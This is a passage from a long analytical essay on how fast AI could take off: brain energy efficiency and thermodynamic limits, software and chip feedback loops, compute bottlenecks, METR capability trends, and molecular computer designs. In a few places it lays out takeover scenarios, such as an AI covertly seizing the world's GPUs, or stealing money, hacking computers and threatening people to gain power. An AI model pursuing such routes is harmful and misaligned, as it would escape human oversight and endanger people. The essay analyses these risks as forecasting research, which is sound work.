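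Shrinking a machine also shortens its wires, which would reduce its power use. In the comments on one reply to Cannell, a commenter argued that if wires produce most of the heat, a smaller machine need not run hotter. Cannell answered that halving the width cuts the cooling surface to a quarter but the heat only to half at best. He may be right, but this is a much weaker obstacle than a brain reaching the temperature of a furnace.

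Cannell's account of speed is more convincing. A machine running on 10 watts can have a large memory that it uses slowly or a small memory that it uses fast. The brain has about 10^14 synapses and never runs faster than about a thousand steps per second. A processor running a million times faster on the same power could use only about 10^8 bytes of memory. The large, slow memory is probably better for an animal that has to learn from decades of experience. An artificial brain of the same design could think a thousand times faster on 10 kilowatts, and he expects speed to be the main advantage of digital minds.

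### Two different limits

The most direct reply was *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, who disputed each step of the estimate, arguing that Cannell had mistaken common engineering practice for physical law.

The first error, on this account, is to treat the energy that holds a bit in place as energy that the machine must lose. A machine can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and only the Landauer minimum has to become heat. Cannell objected that this minimum applies only if erasure is extremely slow or fails half the time. He was right that speed matters, since fast erasure produces extra heat. But the limit follows from losing one full bit of information, which happens when erasure works every time, so it doesn't depend on erasure being unreliable.

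DaemonicSigil also saw no reason for a machine to multiply in analog form. Erasing the sixteen bits in two eight-bit numbers, at about 0.02 eV each, takes 0.32 eV, nearly 20,000 times less than Cannell's 6,000 eV. Cannell called the comparison nonsense because it leaves out the multiplier itself. By his count, even a minimal digital design has about 10,000 transistors and 100,000 wire segments, and if each segment loses 0.1 eV, the total is no lower than for the analog version.

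Thermodynamics sets no minimum on the energy needed to move a bit. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and the energy spent launching it can be recovered when it slows down. Cannell had already made exceptions for light signals and superconducting wires, but he considered optical parts too large for most of the wiring on a chip and superconductors impractical. DaemonicSigil thought he dismissed superconductors too quickly, since some work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

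Cannell's general answer was that he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers, which lose the energy of each bit as they compute. Brains and all commercial chips work this way. The alternatives would need reversible designs, which he considers slow, bulky and sensitive to noise. He accepted that he should have written "limits for conventional computation" more consistently. DaemonicSigil agreed that a reliable bit requires about 1 eV with current technology.

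Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Cannell comes from using two different limits, and both could be roughly right about their own. Dividing 10 watts by Cannell's 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second gives 10^-13 to 10^-14 joules per operation. That is 200,000 to 2 million times DaemonicSigil's physical limit of 0.32 eV, a range that includes Yudkowsky's figure of half a million. It is only 5 to 50 times Cannell's minimum for conventional machines.

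Cannell rejected this reading of Yudkowsky. He argued that because Yudkowsky blamed ion pumping for the brain's inefficiency, he must have been comparing the brain with other conventional machines. In that case Yudkowsky was wrong, because a millionfold improvement would leave about 1 eV for each synaptic operation, which is enough for one reliable bit in a conventional machine but far too little for a multiplication. Cannell added that if Yudkowsky did mean reversible machines, he had conceded the main point, because an AI would have to develop an exotic technology before it could exploit the gap.

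This last argument matters most for takeoff. Cannell compared himself to a physicist checking whether a planned bomb test will set fire to the atmosphere, who does not have to prove that no future device could. His critics replied that the comparison leaves out what the AI itself might invent. A system better than people at engineering might develop reversible chips, optical wiring or something nobody has thought of, and only one of these would need to work. The strength of Cannell's case therefore depends on how quickly such a system could turn a physical possibility into working hardware, which cannot be determined from calculations about the brain.

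### How much energy a wire has to lose

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher trained as a physicist, thought Cannell was wrong about ordinary wires too. His *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) starts with how a chip sends a bit. The chip sets one end of a wire to a high or low voltage, and a transistor at the other end responds. An ordinary transistor needs about half a volt to switch cleanly, but the wire's signal would stand out from the electrical noise at less than a thousandth of a volt.

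Chip designers use the transistor's voltage for the wires too because it is easy. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so a voltage nearly a thousand times higher than necessary wastes close to a million times as much energy. To avoid this, engineers would have to put a tiny voltage converter in front of every transistor or invent a switch that works at about a thousandth of a volt. One candidate for such a switch is a microscopic mechanical contact that carries the charge of many electrons, so a much lower voltage could move it. Byrnes knew of laboratory demonstrations of some of these ideas and saw no physical obstacle, but he did not expect a commercial version soon. He also agreed with Cannell that optical and superconducting links would not replace most on-chip wiring for the foreseeable future.

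Byrnes objected to modelling a wire as a row of tiles, because the voltage on a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises along its whole length at practically the same time. No bit passes from tile to tile, so nothing has to be erased on the way. A commenter traced the tiles to a 2012 paper by Cavin, Lugli and Zhirnov and related work. The commenter reported that those engineers used tiles to estimate the energy needed to copy a switch's output to several neighbours in the densest possible chip, but used the same formula as Byrnes for longer wires.

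Another participant, spxtr, offered a counterexample. If 1 watt of signal enters 100 metres of a commercial coaxial cable at 5 gigahertz, 94 milliwatts come out and the rest becomes heat. The standard formula for a noisy channel gives the cable a capacity of 160 billion bits per second. The loss is therefore about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 1/200 of the 10 femtojoules that Cannell had treated as the minimum.

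Cannell narrowed his claim in response. He regretted using the word "fundamental" and said he had meant a trade-off between size and energy. He accepted that a thick cable can be very efficient, but said that in a machine packed as tightly as possible, where single electrons carry the bits, each bit will use about as much energy as he had estimated. He thought it was significant that thin nerve fibres and on-chip copper wires lose similar amounts of energy, because evolution and human engineers had reached the same result with entirely different materials.

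Byrnes regarded this as a fairly mild coincidence. His own formula, which uses only the transistor's voltage and the wire's electrical properties, also gives about the right losses for present chips, so the match with real chips cannot show that Cannell's model is correct. Byrnes's remedy is to lower the voltage rather than thicken the wires, so the trade-off does not rule it out. Cannell's estimate describes today's dense wiring well, but he has not shown that wiring of the same density must always lose so much energy.

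### A prize for checking the claims

In April 2023, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced a $250 prize for anyone who seriously examined Cannell's ideas. He had given a talk on them but could not judge the physics himself. He promised to reward new technical arguments without ruling on who was right. He leaned towards Cannell then, and thought DaemonicSigil's post had retreated to the weaker claim that exotic reversible machines might escape the limits.

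The contest drew more than a hundred detailed comments. In July, *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* named four winners: Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil, who worked on the 2023 estimate of the limits of silicon chips. Each received $150, some of it paid by Cannell. DaemonicSigil won for a later post with calculations and experiments on the time and energy it takes to erase a bit. Erdil had pressed both sides to say exactly where they disagreed, and was the first to suggest testing the wiring claim on a real cable.

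Gietelink Oldenziel ended up "much more skeptical" of Cannell. He had not realised how far some of the claims departed from standard physics, and he thought the tile model was probably invalid. He still found the discussion of trade-offs between memory, speed and energy sensible. His verdict carries limited weight because he described himself as a layman and was not judging correctness. It matters more that the winning arguments used textbook formulas, and that Cannell answered the strongest of them by restating what he had meant.

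### Using more power than a brain

Many of Cannell's critics were willing to grant all of his claims about physics. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory and run it from a power station. Another forum user, Vaniver, compared brains to birds, which fly a long way on few calories. Jet aircraft use much more fuel but fly faster, which is practical because fuel is easy to get. Yudkowsky made a related point in 2021, writing that nobody would predict the date of human-level AI by asking when computers could draw 20 watts.

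Energy costs support the critics. At Cannell's figure of a kilowatt per brain-scale AI, power and cooling would cost about $2,000 a year for each one. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo did not think that energy mattered much at that price. Byrnes calculated that even for a machine drawing a thousand times the power of a brain, electricity would cost well below the minimum wage where he lived. He expected the world to run out of GPUs long before it ran out of electricity for them.

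Cannell largely agreed about early human-level AI. He expected machines to surpass people, mainly by running faster on more power. But he thought energy would seriously constrain a superintelligence able to overpower humanity, because it would need a vast amount of computing. A one-gigawatt power station could supply about a million GPUs, which in 2023 was several years of NVIDIA's output of high-end chips. The data centre would cost more than $100 billion, and the models it produced would be expensive to run. He doubted that even 100,000 copies of the next GPT model could easily disempower humanity.

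He added that extra chips do not automatically make a mind faster. He estimated that holding one brain-sized network in memory takes about a thousand GPUs, which can run about a thousand copies of it at human speed. A million GPUs would therefore run a million copies at human speed, rather than one mind a thousand times faster. This is a real limitation, but a million tireless researchers who share everything they learn would still be a large change.

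Habryka replied that by this stage the argument no longer depended on energy efficiency, because chips and better algorithms were in short supply. This seems right, since the price of a data centre and the output of chip factories are practical obstacles that would be much the same if the brain were a million times less efficient.

### How fast an AI could add hardware

Cannell's sequel relies more on these practical obstacles. In it, he considers an AI slightly better than people trying to improve itself by orders of magnitude within days or weeks. New chips take months or years to arrive, so he thought the AI would need either molecular nanotechnology or control of existing GPUs.

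He dismissed the first route by arguing that living cells are already near the best possible nanomachines. They copy DNA with close to the minimum energy, and the Landauer limit applies to this work because building a particular arrangement of matter is irreversible. Workable nanotechnology would therefore resemble biology, and a computer made with it would resemble a warehouse of brains in vats, which would take years to train. Even if he is right about the energy cells use to build things, what they build may not be the best possible computer, because a factory that used as much energy as a cell could still make hardware that no cell makes.

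For the second route, he estimated in 2023 that the world had under a million high-end GPUs, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP/s, so an AI that seized them all could perform about 10^26 FLOP in a day. He estimated that training a human-level system takes 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, and assumed that each further level of ability takes ten times as much as the one before. At the high end of that range, the AI could not complete even one more level in a week, while at the low end it might complete three. It would also have to take over nearly every chip unnoticed and train efficiently across all of them, which he considered unlikely.

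The stock of chips has grown a great deal since then. Six or seven of the 100-megawatt Rubin sites described earlier would match Cannell's 2023 total at sixteen-bit precision, and a single site would exceed it at four-bit precision. Cannell expected such growth but thought it would also strengthen everyone else, since an AI trying to pull ahead would face a civilisation with better AI of its own.

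He also had to rule out a sudden leap in software, and admitted that this part of his case was "softer and less quantitative". Evolution shaped the brain's wiring and learning rules over the same period as its cells, so he expected them to be well optimised too. Human researchers also arrived at neural networks independently, which he took as a sign that there is no radically better method left to find. He therefore forecast mostly smooth progress, though at a pace he called "crazy transformative", leading to a singularity in about 2048.

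## The case that software and chip numbers will set the pace

Yudkowsky and Cannell disagree about how far computers are from their physical limits, but both think the distance matters for takeoff. Other writers think it matters little for the first leap past human ability, because AI developers can write better software and buy more ordinary chips long before anyone can build a molecular computer.

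Recent growth supports this view. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites Epoch AI's estimates that the computing power behind leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms have tripled what each unit of computing power can achieve every year. Energy efficiency has improved by only about 40% a year, which is about an eighth of the total growth on a logarithmic scale. The electrical power needed to train leading models was doubling every year, so bigger sites contributed about twice as much as better efficiency.

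### Three feedback loops

Davidson and his co-writers work with Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. They ask what would happen if AI systems took over the work of improving AI, and they divide that work into three feedback loops.

In the software loop, AI systems improve training algorithms, data and other software. This produces better AI systems, which improve the software further. Training a new leading model takes about three months, though developers can improve a finished model much faster, for example by fine-tuning it.

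In the chip technology loop, AI does the research that people now do at companies such as NVIDIA, its manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, which builds the machines that print chips. Factories can start printing a new design within weeks but need much longer to make enough chips to matter. NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every twelve months, which suggests factories take about a year to make as many new chips as already exist.

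In the chip production loop, robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials. A new chip factory takes years to build.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, because it is entirely virtual and AI companies already have the data and control the workflows. Chip research also needs physical experiments, and its experts pass much of their knowledge directly to apprentices, so AI has less data to train on. Production would come last because it requires robots that can do a very wide range of physical jobs.

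A loop speeds up if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result, because the next doubling then arrives sooner. For software, Davidson and a colleague estimated 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of effort, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Within that range the loop could either speed up or slow down, so the odds in the table are little better than informed guesses.

| Feedback loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that this loop alone makes progress accelerate | Room to increase effective compute |
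|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a model | about 50% | about 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | many months to make enough new chips | about 65% | about 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | years to build factories | about 80% | about 5 orders of magnitude, using energy captured on Earth |

Because of these delays, Davidson and colleagues consider a takeoff of minutes to days very unlikely. Even under very aggressive assumptions, a takeoff model they consulted gave a transition of months. But the delays could shrink as technology improves. A population of fruit flies can double in days, and each new fly has a brain, so self-copying hardware can in principle grow much faster than today's chip industry, although a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software.

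Molecular computers would belong to the chip technology loop, and nanofactories to the production loop, so the software loop would have a head start on both. How much that matters depends on how far software can improve without better hardware. In one scenario that Davidson and his co-writers find plausible, software improves effective compute by six or more orders of magnitude within months, and the resulting AI then speeds up work on hardware. In another, software stalls after about three orders of magnitude, and further progress requires better chips and more factories. Denser hardware would be much more likely to affect the first leap in the second scenario.

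### Where the ceilings come from

Forethought derived the software ceiling by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's learning takes about 10^24 FLOP, based on about thirty years at Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing speed. In March 2025 Forethought projected that GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train, assuming that training compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each operation in such a model were as useful as one in a brain, people would learn with 10^5 times less computation than GPT-6.

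Forethought then argued that a program could learn more efficiently than a person. People spend little of their lives on focused study, much of what they see and hear teaches them little, and evolution produced the brain by blind search. These factors might add another four to ten orders of magnitude, for a total of nine to fifteen, with a midpoint of twelve.

The first part of this sum depends on how much computing a brain does, and Carlsmith's plausible range puts the gap at three to seven orders of magnitude. The count also leaves out evolution, which gave the brain its starting design. A programmer could build in an equally good design, but would have to find it first. The second part is even weaker, because it relies on judgement about learners better than any that exist, and because its high end is a million times its low end.

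Even a modest share of the estimated improvement would be a large gain without new hardware, but the estimate is a ceiling and doesn't show how quickly software could approach it. At the recent rate of threefold improvement a year, software would take about 25 years to gain twelve orders of magnitude. A fast software takeoff would therefore require the loop to accelerate a great deal.

For chips, Forethought started from 10^13 FLOP per joule, which newer chips still roughly match at low precision. It used Epoch AI's estimate that chips of the present kind could improve about 200-fold, or a little over two orders of magnitude. At 40% a year, that would take about sixteen years. The Landauer limit allows about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement if each FLOP erases ten bits.

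The weakest part of the chip estimate is the assumption that each operation erases only ten bits. Cannell's minimal multiplier has about 10,000 transistors, and if each operation erased 10,000 bits, the ceiling would be only about 3.5 orders of magnitude above today's chips, though reversible computing could raise it.

Forethought's production estimate multiplies two factors. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity at the time, and that share could perhaps grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these give a 300,000-fold increase, or a little over five orders of magnitude, though the solar part would require construction on a scale that nobody has attempted.

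On these figures, going from the best conventional chips to irreversible molecular ones would add about four orders of magnitude. Davidson et al. estimate that three orders of magnitude of effective compute have recently produced one improvement as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At that rate, the molecular chips would provide slightly more than one such step, while software could provide four. This is a strong reason to doubt that density will decide the first leap, although it assumes that more compute will keep improving ability at the same rate.

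### A sudden leap on existing hardware

Steven Byrnes, who disputed Cannell's account of wiring, expects a sudden takeoff without any of this hardware. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom*, he argues that superintelligence will come from a different kind of algorithm that learns more like the brain does, not from today's language models. He thinks the brain relies on a fairly simple learning method that researchers have not yet found. He expects that once someone has a version that clearly outperforms language models, reaching superintelligence will take little further research.

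Such an AI might need no more than one chip per human-level mind, including the computing it uses to keep learning. A single Rubin is fast enough by Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, but its memory is a harder limit. Even by Olin-Ammentorp's lowest estimate, a brain stores about 200 times as much as the chip, so the new algorithm would have to store knowledge far more compactly than a brain does.

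If Byrnes is right, a large hardware overhang already exists, and the discovery could come from a small group using ordinary machines. Like Yudkowsky, he expects a sudden leap, but his explanation does not depend on nanotechnology. He also thinks the AI could gain power without it, possibly within days or weeks, by earning or stealing money, breaking into computers, and hiring or threatening people to act for it. He accepts that it would not know things it had no way of finding out.

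Critics reply that the first version of a new algorithm would probably be inefficient. It would run on a large cluster, perhaps combined with a language model, and take a noticeable time to pass through the range of human ability. They expect a large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

Some critics also argue that without the self-supplying factory of Yudkowsky's story, the AI would still depend on human power stations and supply chains. Byrnes answers that solar cells and chips last for decades, and that an AI with a few robots could scavenge both. It could later make chips with electron beams, which is slow but needs much simpler machines than commercial factories use.

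The human brain is good evidence that a powerful and compact learning method exists. It is much weaker evidence about how easily researchers could find it or how quickly a prototype would improve, and Byrnes's forecast of a sudden leap depends on both.

### Would research stall without more chips?

The main objection to a software takeoff is that AI research needs experiments. Researchers rarely know in advance whether an idea will work, and testing it takes chips. If the supply of chips stayed fixed, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. They could plan experiments more carefully, but as the easy discoveries ran out, each new one would take more experiments.

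Economists measure this problem with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which describes how well one input can replace another. Above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips. Below 1, the shortage eventually stops progress from speeding up, however many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put σ into a model of algorithmic progress:

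dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing power used for research, L is the research labour of people and AIs, and θ is a constant. The function F combines K and L in a way that depends on σ. The exponent φ determines whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel.

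If σ is above 1, software progress can become explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1, and existing evidence leaves that possible. If σ is below 1, F has a ceiling while K is fixed, so an explosion requires φ to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

They estimated σ from how much more computing OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used per employee as chips became cheaper relative to researchers. They had 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company for one year. When they treated raw computing power as the input, σ came out at 2.58, so researchers could easily replace chips. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one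 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make extra researchers useless without more experiments.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, the ratio a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption amounts to holding the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell to 0.89, just on the other side of the dividing line, when they checked it using a different way of calculating the price of computing. Whitfill has also accepted that σ could fall over time, in which case a software takeoff might start but not last.

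Epoch AI made the objection with a figure from another industry. One study of American manufacturing put σ between labour and capital at 0.7, and Epoch AI argued that a value this low would end a software-only takeoff before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson reconstructed the calculation in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If labour and computing power count equally and σ is below 1, an unlimited supply of researchers can speed up progress by at most

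maximum speed-up = 2^(−1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If σ is 0.7, ρ is about −0.4 and the maximum speed-up is about sixfold. Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum between 2 and 100 times.

Davidson thinks these figures make AI research look more constrained than it is. Manufacturing studies compare cases in which the ratio of labour to capital differs by perhaps a factor of two, while a takeoff would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers but not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that raising every researcher to the level of the best would speed up progress sixfold. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments.

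One objection to that last point is that discoveries may depend on experiments close to the size of the largest models, which grow as fast as the algorithms improve. Davidson has a good answer. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer experiments near that size, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which would allow a speed-up of at least thirtyfold. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* had assumed a value of 0, with no ceiling, which he now considers a little too optimistic. He bases his range largely on his own sense, and that of researchers he talked to, that a lower ceiling would be implausible. Although he defends the idea of a software takeoff, he puts the chance of gaining five orders of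 magnitude in under a year without new hardware at only 10 to 40%.

A compute bottleneck would also make better hardware more valuable. An AI company might have far more good ideas than it could test, and a sudden increase in computing power would let it work through the backlog. Additional conventional chips would relieve the shortage first. If the shortage lasted until molecular computers were available, they could cause the abrupt acceleration that software alone had not.

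### What ordinary chips have delivered so far

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. In METR's original chart, the horizons of the leading models doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

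The trend is more reliable than the exact length of any model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. After studying 228 tasks, Fithian (2026) concluded in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

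AI models have improved at mathematics as well as coding. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven the gains in both fields, where a computer can check solutions automatically.

Some evidence also suggests that the software loop has begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. But estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

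If overall AI progress has doubled in speed, researchers must have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026) reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that software must be improving two to three times faster, because it is only one source of progress. If labour and experiments matter equally, with σ at 1, researchers must be working four to nine times faster to achieve that. She raises the figure to about ten because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. A two- or threefold gain in software does not settle the argument about bottlenecks, because software could speed up about sixfold even with Epoch AI's manufacturing figure.

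The number of chips may explain more of the acceleration than METR's estimate suggests. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but researchers also use chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when researchers work faster, their company has good reason to buy them more computing power. After allowing for such an increase, he estimates that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration. AI assistance and chip numbers would then be reinforcing each other without a new kind of hardware.

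Progress has been slower where answers are hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from benchmarks with data on work inside two AI companies. The projected length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time was 33 times the length at OpenAI and 41 times the length at Google.

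These weaknesses could delay superhuman AI, since choosing what to research takes judgement. But AI running on conventional chips already speeds up its own development, while nobody has built a nanofactory or a useful molecular computer, so superhuman AI will probably come before molecular manufacturing. The main uncertainty is how long progress on conventional hardware can continue, because a stall lasting decades would give molecular manufacturing time to catch up.

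If superhuman AI comes before molecular computers, it might still design them and use them for a second leap. Forethought's ceilings leave room for that, particularly if reversible computing works. The speed of the second leap would depend on how quickly the AI could get the first of these machines built.

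## How much computing matter can do before heat stops it

Forethought's ceilings are physical limits and don't specify a machine that could reach them. A few engineers have designed such machines on paper, in enough detail to estimate their size, speed and power. The two most relevant designs are Drexler's rod logic and a later computer made entirely of hinged bars. Nobody has built either, and whether anyone could is a separate question. Their figures are still useful because the designs specify parts whose friction, heat and errors critics can check.

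### Operations per joule

| Machine or limit | Operations per joule | Operation counted | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin, whole site | 1.4 × 10^13 | four-bit FLOP | NVIDIA's peak rating |
| Best possible conventional silicon | 4.7 × 10^15 | four-bit FLOP | calculation |
| Rod logic | about 10^16 | instruction | calculation from a design |
| Landauer limit, if each FLOP erases ten bits | 3 × 10^19 | eight-bit FLOP | calculation |
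| Links and rotary joints | 1.28 × 10^21 | FLOP | calculation from simulated friction |

Only the Rubin exists, and its figure is a rating, not a measurement taken while running a program. The silicon limit comes from a model of transistors and wires. The Landauer figure combines a physical law with Forethought's assumption about erased bits. The figures for the two molecular designs depend on estimates of friction between parts that nobody has built. The hinged-bar computer could exceed the Landauer figure because it would be reversible.

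Instructions and FLOP are only roughly comparable. An instruction might add two whole numbers or fetch one from memory, and a simple processor needs many instructions for one high-precision FLOP. But multiplying two four-bit numbers takes far less circuitry than carrying out a general instruction.

The table therefore probably understates rod logic's efficiency for AI when it shows rod logic as only twice as efficient as the best possible silicon. The rod logic figure is for a general-purpose processor that uses a million gates to carry out one instruction per cycle. If engineers arranged the same gates as small multipliers, each with the 10,000 switches that Cannell counted, a hundred multipliers could work at once, giving about 10^18 low-precision operations per joule.

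### How far silicon can go

Ho and colleagues calculated that the limit for silicon is about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 microprocessors. That limit is about 300 times the efficiency of a whole Rubin site, which also needs power for cooling and other equipment.

Computers doubled their operations per joule about every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, and about every 2.7 years after that. At the slower rate, a 200-fold gain would take about twenty years, compared with sixteen at the recent pace of AI chips. Progress would probably slow toward the end as engineers approached the limit.

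Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* modelled the speed of individual chips and predicted an earlier end to progress. It fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that smaller transistors and more processor cores explained almost all their improvement. If transistors cannot shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, the model predicts that progress will stop between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

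A single Rubin performs 3.5 × 10^16 four-bit FLOP/s. This does not refute the forecast, which excluded low-precision numbers and the specialized circuits that do most AI arithmetic, but it shows how much designers can gain without smaller transistors. The model also excluded chips with several layers of circuitry, which could keep adding transistors to the same area after transistors stop shrinking.

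Heat makes it difficult to stack circuits in layers. Seet, Ouldridge and Doye (2022), in *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits*, note that three-dimensional silicon chips exist but that heat largely confines them to low-power uses. They also cite an estimate that an ordinary transistor needs at least 100 kT to switch, which is about 4 × 10^-19 joules at room temperature and more than a hundred times the Landauer limit for one bit. If every layer loses this much energy per switch, adding layers soon produces more heat than the stack's surface can release.

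### Rod logic

Drexler's design uses the positions of rods where electronic computers use voltages. A knobbed rod about a nanometre wide slides inside a housing and crosses a second knobbed rod at right angles. In one position, the first rod's knob blocks the second rod's knob, so the second rod stays put when the clock mechanism pulls on it. If the first rod has slid to its other position, the same pull moves the second rod, which can then block or release others. A small force on the blocking rod can control a larger force on the rod it blocks, much as a small voltage controls a larger current in a transistor.

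Two input rods that cross the same output rod can form a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Each input rod could block the output rod when the input is 0, so that the output rod moves only if both inputs are 1. Movement would then represent an output of 0. Designers can build any other logic function from NAND gates. According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999), one gate would occupy about 16 cubic nanometres. That volume of diamond contains about 2,800 atoms.

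The machine also needs memory. In a simplified version of Drexler's register, a tiny ball rests on one side of a barrier or the other, and its side represents the bit. Resetting the register takes three steps:

1. The machine lowers the barrier, and heat makes the ball wander freely between the two sides.
2. A spring-loaded rod pushes the ball to the side that stands for 0. This takes about kT ln 2 of work, which turns into heat.
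3. The machine raises the barrier again.

To write a 1, an input rod first pushes the ball back against the spring. The machine can later recover the energy used in this push, but not the energy used in the reset, which is the mechanical form of the Landauer loss from erasing a bit.

Drexler's benchmark computer has a million gates and 10,000 registers in a cube 400 nanometres wide. It would carry out about 10^9 instructions per second on 60 billionths of a watt. A cubic metre of these computers would carry out about 10^28 instructions per second on 10^12 watts.

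A gate in this machine would lose only 1.3 × 10^-23 joules per cycle, about 1/200 of the Landauer limit, because a blocked or released rod slides back afterwards and the gate erases nothing. The registers do erase information. If the computer reset all 10,000 of them in every cycle, it would release at least 2.9 × 10^-17 joules, which is about half of its total energy use and more than the gates would lose to friction. Freitas reports that Merkle, a computer scientist who worked on several of these designs, suggested that nearly reversible operation could cut the energy per instruction at least a hundredfold, but with a slower clock.

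Rod logic would not be especially fast. Mechanical signals travel through diamond at about the speed of sound, 10^4 metres per second. They could cross the 400-nanometre processor in 40 trillionths of a second, but would need a millionth of a second, or a thousand clock cycles, to cross a centimetre. Freitas expected electronic parts of similar size to switch a thousand to ten thousand times faster. He also thought that mechanical designs were easier to understand and model, which helps explain why they are so common in this literature. Rod logic is only one example of what might be achieved, and a better nanocomputer might not be mechanical.

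### A megawatt in a cubic centimetre

In the debate over the upload race, Yudkowsky guessed that a cubic metre of nanocomputers drawing a megawatt would be plenty for the leading team. At rod-logic figures, a megawatt would drive only one cubic centimetre at full speed:

10^6 watts × 10^16 instructions per joule = 10^22 instructions per second

If each brain needs 10^15 operations per second, this would support ten million brains at human speed, or a thousand running 10,000 times as fast, as in Yudkowsky's story. With the same power, Rubin chips at their rated performance would support about 14,000 brains at human speed, and silicon at its limit would support 4.7 million.

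Uploads may need far more computing than that. If each one needed 10^18 operations per second, the megawatt could power ten thousand uploads at human speed, or only one at ten thousand times human speed. Yudkowsky's guess therefore depends at least as much on how detailed an upload has to be as on the hardware.

The cubic centimetre would be extremely hard to cool. Cooling it with water that warms by 50 degrees would require about five litres per second. Even if the cube were hollow, the water would have to flow through it at nearly 50 metres per second. If rod logic filled Yudkowsky's entire cubic metre and ran at full speed, it would use 10^12 watts, more than a quarter of the world's average electricity output.

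Drexler planned to cool such machines from the inside. A refrigerant would flow at close to the speed of sound through channels that branch repeatedly, as blood vessels do, so that every part lay near a fine channel. The capabilities proposed in *Nanosystems* include logic gates of about 10 cubic nanometres and cooling for a cubic centimetre that gives off 100 kilowatts. That is enormous by present standards, but a cubic centimetre of rod logic would produce ten times as much heat at full speed, or one megawatt. The owner would have to run the cube at a tenth of its speed or spread the same megawatt over ten cubic centimetres.

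Spreading the parts out would not reduce the number of brains per megawatt. One megawatt spread through a cubic metre averages only one watt per cubic centimetre, which an ordinary flow of water could remove. Once cooling sets the limit, packing in more, smaller gates adds no computing unless they also use less energy per operation, because the extra gates would have to sit idle.

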